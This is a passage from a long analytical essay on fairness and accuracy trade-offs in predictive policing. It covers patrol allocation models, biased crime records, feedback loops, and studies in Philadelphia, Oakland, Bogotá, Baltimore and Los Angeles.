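Now suppose police have six officers for the same two districts, and each officer can catch one offender. Sending all six to the first district catches six people. Sending five to the first and one to the second also catches six, and it gives offenders in both districts the same 50% chance of being caught.

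*Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities* (Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol, 2021) proves that police can equalise the chance of detection across any number of districts without catching fewer people, if they know how many offences each district has and can divide officers' time. They do this by assigning officers in proportion to offences. If there are fewer officers than offences, every officer then catches someone, and the chance of detection is the same everywhere.

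The rule therefore requires an even split if stops are random and a five-to-one split if officers make no mistakes. A city that adopts the rule has to judge how skilled its officers are before it can decide how many to send to each district.

Equalising detection can have perverse results if police are better at identifying offenders in one district than in another, a possibility that Elzayn and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose officers recognise offenders in the first district but stop people at random in the second. To equalise detection with 100 stops, police would have to make about 99 of them in the second district, almost all of innocent people. They would catch about one offender in total, whereas ten stops in the first district would have caught ten.

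Equal chances of detection are also harder to achieve when each officer must stay in one district. With five officers instead of six, police could give the two districts exactly the same chance only by leaving all five idle. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) prove in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* that the price of fairness has no upper limit when units are indivisible. If officers can split their shifts, the price of fairness is at most 1/α, which is 10 when the tolerance α is ten percentage points. In the example, splitting shifts removes the loss entirely, because police can assign 4.17 officers to the first district and 0.83 to the second and still catch five people.

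### Why uncertain counts bring the loss back

Police have to assign officers before they know how many offences will occur, so some officers will be in places where there is nobody to catch. Donahue and Kleinberg illustrate the problem with two villages that share two generators. Each week, there is a 40% chance that storms cut off two houses in village A, and a 70% chance that they cut off three houses in village B. Nobody can move the generators once a storm has begun.

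| Generators in A | Generators in B | Chance that a house in need gets one | Houses served per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% in A, 67% in B | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% in A, 33% in B | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% in both | 1.16 |

The last row, which is not part of their example, treats the generators as divisible. Exact fairness then leads to a 17% loss, because a generator in A is idle in 60% of weeks and one in B in only 30%. Likewise, an officer is idle more often in a district where offences are sporadic.

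Donahue and Kleinberg calculate the chance per person, whereas Elzayn and colleagues average the share of offences detected each day. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a district has one offence on half of all days and nine on the other half, and its only officer always detects exactly one a day. The average daily share is 56%, but the officer detects only 20% of all offences. The second figure better describes the chance that any one offence will be detected.

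The loss disappears if the counts in every district follow the same pattern on a different scale, for example if one district's quiet days and busy days both have twice as many offences as another's. Officers assigned in proportion to average offences are then idle equally often everywhere. Donahue and Kleinberg show that this holds for exponential distributions and for Weibull distributions with the same shape. For power laws, where a few days are far worse than the rest, they often found a loss of about 9%.

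Crime counts are closer to a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so counts vary proportionally less in busy districts than in quiet ones, and some loss remains. Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol prove that the loss is small if counts rarely fall far below their average. But their formula guarantees a loss of no more than about 11% only with around 1,000 offences per district per day. The actual loss may be small with far fewer offences, but it has to be measured.

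### The Philadelphia experiment

Elzayn and colleagues measured this trade-off using crimes reported in Philadelphia between 2006 and 2016. They combined all types of crime, from assault to fraud and gambling. The 21 police districts averaged between 7.4 and 43.5 crimes a day. They assumed that officers make no errors and each catch at most one offender a day. For several sizes of police force, they then compared the best overall allocation of officers with the best α-fair allocation.

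With 50 officers, requiring fairness did not reduce the number of offences detected at tolerances of ten percentage points or more. With 400 officers, there was no reduction at a tolerance of four points.

The result for 400 officers is much more impressive than the result for 50. The 21 districts had about 513 crimes a day, so 50 officers can catch at most about 10% of them. A tolerance of ten percentage points would let police detect 5% of offences in one district and 15% in another, three times the share. 400 officers can catch up to 78%, so a gap of four points is minor.

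At stricter tolerances, the number of crimes caught dropped sharply, because the researchers assigned only whole officers to each district. In the quietest district, one officer raises the chance of detection by about 14 points. Suppose there are 50 officers and the tolerance is three points. If police send one officer to the quietest district, every other district needs a chance of at least 11%, which takes more than 50 officers in all. If they send none, no other district may have a chance above 3%, so most of the officers must stay at the station.

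Larger forces usually had a smaller relative loss, but at tolerances between three and four points, the loss was greater with 200 officers than with 100. The extra officers could catch more offenders under the unrestricted plan but were of no use under the fair plan.

The severe losses would probably shrink if officers could divide their shifts between districts. The finding of no loss at looser tolerances depends on the assumption that officers never stop the wrong person. If they stopped people at random, the loss in Philadelphia would depend on how much crime per resident varied between districts, and it could be large.

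### Learning from the offences that officers find

The analysis so far assumes that police know how often each number of offences occurs. In practice, they may see only what their officers find. Suppose ten officers can each find at most one offender and never miss one who is there. If they find seven offenders, there were exactly seven, but if they find ten, there could have been any number from ten up.

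Elzayn and colleagues prove that this can make very strict tolerances impractical. Two districts might look identical on ordinary days but differ on very rare ones, when almost half the residents offend in one and all of them do in the other. To tell the districts apart, police would have to send each one half as many officers as it has residents, for many days.

Such districts are contrived, so the researchers assume Poisson counts instead. Police then need to learn only one number per district, the average, which the algorithm estimates as follows:

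1. It begins by dividing the officers evenly between districts.
2. Each day, it records how many offenders the officers found and whether every officer found one.
3. It estimates the average for each district that makes these records most likely.
4. It computes the best α-fair allocation for those averages and uses it the next day. If this would leave a district without officers, it repeats the previous allocation, because an unpoliced district produces no data.

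If a district has three officers and all three find someone on 32% of days, the district averages about two offences a day; if they all do so on 88% of days, it averages about five. The algorithm can use this pattern to estimate offences that nobody detected, which lets it avoid a feedback loop as long as its assumptions hold. But if the district has 40 offences a day, all three officers will find someone every day, and the records will look the same as if it had 60. The algorithm therefore learns faster with a larger force.

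The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated days drawn from the Philadelphia data, with 500 officers and a tolerance of five points. It settled on a nearly optimal allocation well before the end of the 2,000-day run. The number of offenders caught approached its target sooner than the gap between districts did. The algorithm underestimated crime in every district, but so consistently that the allocation was about right.

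The real counts varied 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as Poisson counts with the same averages, perhaps partly because of seasons and long-term trends. But Elzayn and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they replaced the real distributions with Poisson ones.

### Catching offenders and preventing crime

In all these results, success means the number of offenders caught. An officer whose presence deters a burglar catches nobody, and so counts as wasted in the model. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that police have other goals and say they chose this one for simplicity.

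An equal chance of detection may be a poor substitute for prevention. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin distinguishes between police who catch offenders after a crime and police who act as sentinels, whose presence stops people from attempting one. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols in hot spots reduced calls about crime by 6–13%.

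*Do More Arrests Reduce Crime?* (Linning, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a city that added patrols and sobriety checkpoints after a drunk driver killed a mother and child. Arrests for drunk driving fell, as did crashes and hospital admissions, yet some residents complained that police were not taking the problem seriously. An allocation model that counts arrests would make the same mistake of treating fewer arrests as a sign of weaker policing.

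Police may nonetheless aim to maximise arrests. Stashko (2023), in *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?*, found that data on stops and searches in US cities fit a model in which officers have this aim, but not one in which they aim to minimise crime.

If the goal is prevention, equal treatment can be the more effective policy. *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) models two groups whose members choose between crime and legal work, and derives the conditions under which policing both with the same intensity reduces total crime. The effect depends on how strongly people respond to police, which may have little to do with how many of them offend. Suppose ten extra patrols would prevent one crime in the first district, where most offenders are hard to deter, and three in the second. Moving ten patrols from the first to the second would then prevent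 two more crimes, although officers would probably make fewer arrests.

Research on courts has reached conflicting conclusions on a similar question. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, find that equal error rates between groups are consistent with minimising crime. They reason that a court deters people best by judging each person on the evidence of what they did, and that using the crime rate of the person's group weakens the incentive to obey the law. Nurhan and Short (2025), in *Modeling Crime Response to Deterrence*, find that if courts must convict everyone at the same estimated probability of guilt, equal false positive rates generally do not minimise crime, though they sometimes do.

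Prevention also makes learning harder. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (2022) points out that a day without crime may mean that the patrol worked or that the area was already quiet. The algorithm tested on the Philadelphia data assumes that the area was already quiet. If a strong police presence deterred most offenders in a district, the algorithm would estimate that few offences occur there and move officers away.

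## Is the measured loss real if crime records are biased?

The accuracy losses in Indianapolis, New York and the four-city study were all measured using recorded crimes. If police record a larger share of crime in some areas than in others, a fairer forecast can seem less accurate even when it predicts just as much crime.

Suppose a city has two areas, east and west, with ten cells each. Ten crimes occur in every cell, but police record eight in each eastern cell and four in each western cell. They can patrol ten cells.

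| Cells flagged | Recorded crimes caught | Actual crimes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in the east | 80 of 120 (67%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Five in each area | 60 of 120 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Splitting the patrols appears to reduce accuracy by a quarter, but patrols catch the same number of actual crimes either way.

Biased records can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Suppose each eastern cell really has 20 crimes and police record 40% of them, while each western cell has five and police record 80%. The records still show eight crimes per eastern cell and four per western cell. But splitting the patrols lowers the share of actual crime caught from 80% to 50%, a relative loss of 37.5% instead of the measured 25%.

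### How large would the bias have to be?

In Indianapolis, the fair model's cells had between 29 and 77 recorded crimes for every 100 in the neutral model's cells, depending on the type of crime. Biased records could account for the whole of the smallest loss only if the share of crimes that police record were 1.3 times as high in the neutral model's cells as in the fair model's. For the largest loss, it would have to be 3.4 times as high. If the two models have some cells in common, the difference in recording rates between the remaining cells would have to be even larger.

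The 45% loss in New York is the same as the loss from replacing ten of 20 areas that have 30 recorded crimes each with areas that have 3 each. If police recorded crime twice as often in the dropped areas as in their replacements, the true loss would still be 40%. There would be no loss if they recorded it ten times as often.

Whether such gaps exist depends on how crimes enter the records. Someone has to report a crime, and police then have to record it. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite figures showing that victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6%. They also give an example from Kensington, where police usually accepted complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from the White working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

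### Drug crime in Oakland

Recorded crime can differ greatly from actual crime for offences that police mostly discover themselves. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. They created an artificial population matching the city's demographics, then used a national health survey to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square.

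Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not White. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The forecasts would have directed patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum and Isaac did not test a fairer forecast, but if their estimates are right, spreading the patrols evenly could greatly reduce measured accuracy without missing more drug use.

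One objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Dealers are less likely to sell near their homes, so the estimates are a poor guide to where they sell.

Another objection is that PredPol did not recommend using its software for drug offences. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided these offences because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum answers that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and that records of any crime may be biased. That is true, but a 200-fold gap in drug arrests is not evidence of a similar gap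 in burglary reports.

### Feedback loops

Patrols can make the records more biased over time. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in flagged areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This result follows fairly directly from the assumed 20%, so the simulation does not show how much extra crime real patrols would find.

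Extra records also inflate the accuracy of the forecast that police already follow. If two sets of cells have equal crime, with 100 recorded crimes each, and patrols add 20 records to one set, moving the patrols to the other set will appear to reduce accuracy by 17%.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop using an urn of red and black balls, with each colour standing for one of two areas. Each day, police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

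Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the red area and an 11% chance in the black area. In the long run, police will patrol only the black area.

If the two areas have equal crime, the outcome depends on chance and on the starting records. The long-run share of patrols in the red area follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, police end up sending about 60% of patrols to the red area, give or take five percentage points, and never learn that the areas are equally risky.

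Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the data wherever police happen to be. Let x be the long-run share of patrols in area A, w the weight of discovered crimes in the data and 1 − w the weight of reported ones. With true crime rates λ(A) and λ(B), the areas produce records in proportion to

A: λ(A) × (1 − w + w·x)

B: λ(B) × (1 − w + w·(1 − x))

The system settles where A's share of these records equals x. Ensign and colleagues applied their model to two parts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the busier one should receive 56.7% of patrols. The formula gives these results for different weights:

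| Weight of discovered crimes | Share of patrols in the busier area |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 0% | 56.7% |

Feedback is therefore a severe problem for drug offences, but it may barely affect forecasts of crimes that victims report, such as burglary. But the urn model may understate the risk. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols with PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts fluctuated widely and seemed to remain vulnerable to feedback even when many crimes were reported. The urn model also divides patrols in proportion to past records, whereas most departments send them only to the top-ranked cells.

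Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data and leaving the forecasting model unchanged. Their correction removes a larger share of the crimes police discover in areas they patrol more often. Suppose police spend 90 of 100 days in one area and 10 in another, and discover a crime on half the days in each. They discover 45 crimes in the first area and 5 in the second. Keeping 10% of the 45 and 90% of the 5 leaves an average of 4.5 crimes in each area, which correctly indicates equal crime.

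In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, the corrected urn approached the true crime rates, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them. But Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crimes, and police discover them, in proportion to actual crime. If residents of one area report a smaller share of crimes, the correction may not work.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

PredPol and HunchLab defended their forecasts as based on victims' reports instead of arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) shows that such forecasts can still be badly biased.

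They based a simulation on a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. In the first half of 2014, between 5% and 18% of residents were victims of a crime, depending on the district, and between 13% and 33% of victims reported it. Two districts illustrate the problem:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 residents | 180 | 130 |
| Share of victims who reported the crime | 13% | 28% |
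| Reports per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |

Usaquén had more crime per resident, but Kennedy had more reports.

The researchers simulated six years of crime at these rates and removed the unreported crimes. They fitted a Hawkes model to about four years of the remaining data and flagged the top 50 one-kilometre cells each day. The model flagged 20% as many cells in Usaquén as it would have with perfect knowledge of crime, and 126% as many in Kennedy.

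The amount of crime needed to flag a cell also varied by district. Cells in Kennedy needed an average of at least 0.27 actual crimes a day, while those in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, needed 0.73. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar disparities. A Hawkes model fitted to all crimes, including unreported ones, flagged about the right number of cells in every district.

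An obvious remedy is to divide each cell's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of flagged cells in each district closer to the correct number, but it often flagged the wrong cells. The correction multiplies every score in a district by the same factor, so it cannot change how the district's cells rank. It therefore cannot fix the error that arises when victims in one cell happened to report fewer crimes than those in the next.

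The simulation may exaggerate this problem because the researchers shrank Bogotá's population to a fortieth of its size to save computing time, and chance matters more when there are fewer crimes. But it assumes that everyone in a district is equally likely to report a crime, which is too optimistic.

Akpinar and colleagues did not test a fairness constraint. Moving patrols from Kennedy to Usaquén could catch more actual crime while appearing to reduce accuracy. But Kennedy is mostly working class and Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, so this would shift patrols from poorer people to richer ones. Reporting had no clear link with wealth. In Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, only 17% of victims reported the crime. Evening out patrols between rich and poor districts would therefore not reliably correct the bias.

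### Small errors in the records

Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, argues that small amounts of bias have little effect on a forecast. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), he simulated 620 crimes in one place, randomly deleted between 2% and 20% of them, and refitted the Hawkes model. The deletions represented officers downgrading crimes, for example by recording a burglary as vandalism. He also added crimes to represent officers upgrading lesser offences.

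Deleting crimes lowered the estimated background rate roughly in proportion to the share deleted. But when less than 20% were deleted, nearly all the estimates stayed within the range that chance alone produced in five simulations without bias. Adding crimes became a concern above about 5%.

Recording bias that is hard to detect in one place could still affect where police go. Suppose 200 cells average 100 burglaries each, and police downgrade 10% of them to lesser offences in half the cells. The number of burglaries in a cell normally varies by about ten, so nobody could spot the bias by comparing two cells. Across all 200, however, the records would show about 10,000 burglaries in one half and 9,000 in the other. Chance variation largely averages out over that many cells, so most of the gap would come from the bias, which would keep moving patrols towards the fully recorded half.

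Brantingham acknowledges that random errors are unrealistic and that locations near the cutoff for being flagged may be more sensitive to bias. The errors in the test were also much smaller than the reporting differences in Bogotá.

Brantingham's argument about the direction of the bias is more persuasive. A prejudiced officer may exaggerate an offence by a Black suspect but play down one against a Black victim. Police learn about most burglaries from victims, so prejudice would tend to reduce recorded burglary in Black neighbourhoods. The true loss from moving patrols away from those neighbourhoods would then be larger than the measured one.

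### When a fairness constraint can improve accuracy

If the records are biased in the opposite direction, a fairness constraint can make a forecast of actual crime more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for equal opportunity (equal false negative rates) in *Recovering from Biased Data*.

Suppose the east and the west each have 100 busy cell-days, 80 of them with crime, and 100 quiet cell-days, 20 of them with crime. Police record every crime in the east but only a random half of those in the west. An error is a flagged cell-day without a crime or an unflagged cell-day with one.

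| Cell-days flagged | Errors according to the records | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Busy ones in the east only | 90 | 140 |
| Busy ones in both areas | 110 | 80 |

A neutral model that minimises recorded errors flags cell-days only in the east, because only 40% of busy cell-days in the west have a recorded crime. It catches 80% of recorded crimes in the east and none in the west, which violates equal opportunity. The best forecast that satisfies equal opportunity flags busy cell-days in both areas. It makes more errors according to the records but far fewer in reality.

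Now suppose that the western records are complete and the west really has half as much crime. The records are the same as before, but the actual errors are 90 without the constraint and 110 with it, so the constraint makes the forecast worse. Nobody could tell from police data alone which situation is the real one.

Blum and Stangl therefore have to assume that the groups have equal base rates. They also assume that police miss crimes at random within the under-recorded group, and that there is plenty of data. If unrecorded crimes are the only source of bias, the constraint leads to the best forecast when

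(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is the under-recorded group's share of the data, η is the error rate of the best possible forecast and ν is the share of that group's crimes that police miss. In the example, r and ν are both 0.5 and η is 0.2, so the left side is 0.2. If the west had more than three times as many cell-days as the east, the condition would fail and the constrained model would do best by flagging nothing in either area.

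Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the constraint cannot recover the best forecast when Blum and Stangl's conditions fail. They also extend the result to cases where the error rate varies and derive conditions under which demographic parity works.

The result depends on the type of fairness constraint. In the example, demographic parity would also lead to the best forecast, because the areas are equally risky. Error-rate parity would rule that forecast out, because correctly predicted crimes that go unrecorded look like false alarms. The forecast's apparent false positive rate is therefore 20% in the east and 40% in the west.

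These results are hard to apply to patrols. Blum and Stangl's best forecast flags only cases with a risk above 50%, and few cells reach that level on a given day. Police also flag a fixed number of cells instead of minimising the total number of errors.

Experiments support the idea that biased data can make a fairer model look less accurate than it is. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) added controlled amounts of bias to artificial data. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), they found that fairness and accuracy rose together when they scored the models against unbiased outcomes. But *How to be fair?* (2024) notes that all but one of their fairness methods failed when the bias affected which cases were in the data rather than how they were labelled. The successful method assumes that some of the data are unbiased, which a NeurIPS reviewer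 (2019) considered a serious limitation.

*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar result using school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that seemed to offer a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. No comparable test exists for patrol forecasts. Even in their simulation of policing in Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues treat the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that occurred.

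### Where the loss is probably real

Police records are more complete for serious violence than for drug offences. In 2018, US victims reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults to the police, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and other sexual assaults, according to figures cited by Akpinar and colleagues. Records of car theft are also fairly complete, partly because owners usually need a police report to claim insurance.

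When most victims report crimes, very large gaps in reporting rates between areas are unlikely. Explaining away the largest loss in Indianapolis would require a 3.4-fold gap for robbery, with reporting rates of around 95% in some areas and 28% in others.

The national reporting gap is much smaller, with 54% of violence against Black victims reported and 46% of violence against White victims. If reporting matched the Black rate in all the neutral model's cells and the White rate in all the fair model's cells, the smallest loss in Indianapolis would shrink from 23% to about 10%, but the largest would shrink only from 71% to 66%. These estimates are rough because the national figures leave out burglary and car theft.

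Research on neighbourhoods also gives little reason to expect a large gap in the reporting of serious violence. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study that linked severe neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. Another found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations.

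Wheeler argues that the racial disparity would remain even with unbiased data. This is plausible for serious violence, because minorities accounted for nearly all stops in 19 of New York's 20 most violent areas. Better records might reorder these areas, but the racial makeup of the areas ranked most violent would change substantially only if recording gaps were much larger than surveys suggest.

If the difference in crime is real, equalising patrols takes protection away from people who are more likely to become victims. The harm is greater if those residents report fewer crimes because they distrust the police. After news spread in Milwaukee that police had beaten an unarmed Black man, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crimes, according to a study that Akpinar and colleagues cite. A forecast based on those reports would already underestimate the need for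 protection, and a rule that moved more patrols away would leave residents with even less.

### What data could settle the question?

Surveys of victims can measure crimes that police never hear about. If victims reported crimes and police recorded those reports at the same rates in the areas that gain patrols and the areas that lose them, the measured loss would be about right. If police records included a larger share of crimes in the areas that lose patrols, the measured loss would be too high.

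The US government surveys around 95,000 households but publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. The Bogotá survey has figures for each district, but they are imprecise. If its 10,000 respondents were evenly spread across 19 districts, a typical district would have about 60 victims. A reporting rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so some of the variation between districts, from 13% to 33%, may be due to chance.

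Most surveys also record where victims live, not where the crime happened. Someone from a quiet suburb whose phone is stolen downtown would count towards the suburb's reporting rate. A survey meant to correct patrol forecasts should ask for both locations.

Reporting rates also change over time. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) notes that departments with strong community ties may receive more reports because residents expect police to act on them. Recorded crime could therefore rise after a city improves its policing.

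A city without a survey can look for unusual patterns in its own records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile may be worth investigating, but it does not prove that crimes are missing. If victims in all the similar areas underreport crime, the comparison will not reveal it.

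Health surveys are more useful than victim surveys for drug offences, because the people involved rarely see themselves as victims. Hospital records could provide a partial check on crime records for serious assaults.

A city can check whether a measured loss is real by comparing the reporting rate among victims in all the cells that would lose patrols with the rate among victims in all the cells that would gain them. It does not need a separate rate for every cell. To reliably detect a difference as small as 54% against 46%, it would need about 600 victims from each group. A difference of 68% against 20%, which is large enough to account for all of the worst loss in Indianapolis, would be detectable with fewer than 20 from each.

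## What happens to fairness and accuracy once patrols follow the forecasts?

Most studies of the trade-off score forecasts against past crimes, as if police had never acted on the forecasts. But patrols prevent some of the predicted crimes and lead to stops, arrests and new records. In field studies in Pittsburgh and another large US jurisdiction, patrols reduced serious crime in flagged cells by roughly 25–30%. If patrols reduce crime by the same percentage everywhere, patrolling a fairer set of cells with 40% less crime will prevent 40% fewer crimes. The harm patrols do is harder to predict because it depends heavily on how officers behave.

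### Three forecasts in a simulated Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting on 1 January 2019. They compared PredPol's Hawkes model with two kernel density maps, one based on the past month of crime and one on the past year. Each simulated day has four steps:

1. The model estimates how crime will be distributed across neighbourhoods, using only the crimes that police know about.
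2. The program assigns officers to neighbourhoods according to that estimate.
3. It takes the day's real crimes from police records and decides at random which ones the officers detect. A crime in a neighbourhood with k officers has a 1 − 0.5ᵏ chance of detection.
4. It adds the detected crimes to the model's data, along with any that residents reported.

The researchers ran this 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either no reports from residents or a 40% chance that residents report a crime. Accuracy here means the share of crimes that officers detect, not the PAI.

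PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in six settings when the researchers compared police with crime, and in five when they compared shares of police alone, though some of its leads were small. Averaged over a wider range of reporting rates, PredPol detected 27.5% more crime than the one-month map but only 4.6% more than the one-year map. Its racial gaps were 5–12% smaller than those of the two maps.

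PredPol's lead in accuracy may also be temporary. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. PredPol's patrols became less even across neighbourhoods in every setting, as would be expected from a feedback loop.

| Settings, out of eight, in which fairness worsened over time | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of police between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
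| Racial gap in police compared with crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The racial gap narrowed only where patrols had initially favoured one group and were shifting towards the other. In a longer simulation, the gap might have reopened in the opposite direction.

The direction of the shift depended on which crimes the model used. With all crimes, PredPol's patrols moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. The places it most often over-policed relative to their crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. With aggravated assaults alone, patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods. A city's choice of crimes to forecast can therefore affect racial fairness as much as its choice of model.

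The simulated patrols never prevent a crime, because the crimes come from a fixed list. The results show how patrols and records influence each other, but not which forecast would make Baltimore safer.

### Why spreading officers out improved accuracy

Accuracy and the unevenness of patrols between neighbourhoods had a correlation of −0.98. Much of this correlation follows from the detection rule, so it may not mean that patrols can be made more even without losing accuracy.

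Under that rule, the first officer in a neighbourhood detects half its crimes, the second adds a quarter and the third an eighth. Moving an officer from a neighbourhood with many officers to one with none therefore usually raises the total number of crimes detected. Suppose police have four officers for two neighbourhoods, one with 20 crimes and one with 10. The last column shows what would happen if each officer instead detected a fixed 10% of a neighbourhood's crimes.

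| Officers in the busier and quieter neighbourhoods | Crimes detected under the study's rule | Crimes detected at 10% per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 18.75 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 22.5 | 7 |
| 2 and 2 | 22.5 | 6 |

Under the first rule, splitting officers evenly detects 20% more crime than concentrating them fully, but under the second it detects 25% less. Under the study's rule, the best allocation generally gives a neighbourhood only one extra officer each time its crime doubles, so a neighbourhood with 16 times as much crime as another should get four more officers.

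Semsar and colleagues had no reliable estimate of the real detection chance, so they chose 0.5 as a neutral value, but that choice affects the answer to this question. A second officer on the same street probably adds less than the first, but one officer is unlikely to detect half the crimes in a whole neighbourhood.

The number of officers also inflates the correlation. With 400 officers instead of 40, more neighbourhoods have at least one, so patrols become more even and detection rises. Within groups of results that shared the same number of officers, type of crime and model, the correlation averaged −0.61 and varied widely from group to group.

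Racial fairness had no such link with accuracy. The racial gap is a difference between averages, so it would be small even if all the officers were sent to just one neighbourhood in each racial category, where they would miss most crime.

### Why comparing models does not measure the cost of fairness

The trade-off may well depend on the measure of fairness and on the city's geography, as Semsar and colleagues infer from their results. But their comparison cannot show this because, unlike the Indianapolis researchers, they never constrained any of the models to be fair.

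Imagine two forecasts for the same city:

| | Crimes caught | Racial gap in patrols | Crimes caught if the gap must be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 10 points | 50 |
| Model Y | 40 | 20 points | 30 |

Under either model, closing the fairness gap lowers accuracy by ten crimes. Comparing the two models doesn't show this trade-off, because Model X is both fairer and more accurate than Model Y.

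To measure how much accuracy PredPol would lose in Baltimore under a limit on the racial gap, researchers would have to run it with and without the limit and let each version build up its own records over the 300 days. The version with the limit might lose less accuracy over time than it did on the first day, because more even patrols would produce less distorted data, but the Baltimore study did not test this.

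### Crime and arrests in the Los Angeles trials

The Los Angeles trials tested whether a more accurate forecast prevents more crime. On each of 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received either the Hawkes model's map or an analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds.

The model's cells contained 4.2% of crimes on days when officers used its map, while the analysts' cells contained 2.2% on days when officers used the analysts' map. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols based on the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

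This does not establish that the better forecast prevented more crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) estimate the reduction under the analysts' maps at 3.5% and acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish this from the 7.4% reduction under the better forecast. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of evidence on crime programmes, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

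The 7.4% figure is also uncertain. It comes from relating crime to the time officers spent in the marked cells, which was not randomly assigned. Officers went there when they were free, and they are less free on days with a lot of crime. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime may therefore arise because low crime leaves officers more time to patrol.

In a simple comparison, police recorded almost the same amount of crime on days with the model's map as on days with the analyst's. In the Foothill division, they recorded 346 crimes over 62 days with the model's map and 347 over 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day, respectively.

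The flagged cells also probably contained less than 7.4% of the crime. In Southwest, they had 4.7% of the division's crime on days when officers did not receive the model's map. Even if patrols had prevented all of it, a larger reduction would require a substantial effect on the surrounding streets.

Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the flagged cells. The model's cells had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' cells, but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the model in Foothill, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. Total arrests in each division did not rise, so the model seems to have changed where police made arrests more than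 how many they made.

The results are reassuring about replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's, but they don't show that either map was fair. The racial shares of arrests would also match if both maps sent officers mainly to minority neighbourhoods. Each map covered a single division, so the model could not move patrols between divisions with different populations. The researchers had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. Semsar and colleagues add that the study did not examine where patrols would concentrate after the algorithm had been used for a long time. Two of the study's three authors were directors of PredPol.

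### Chronic and temporary hot spots in Pittsburgh

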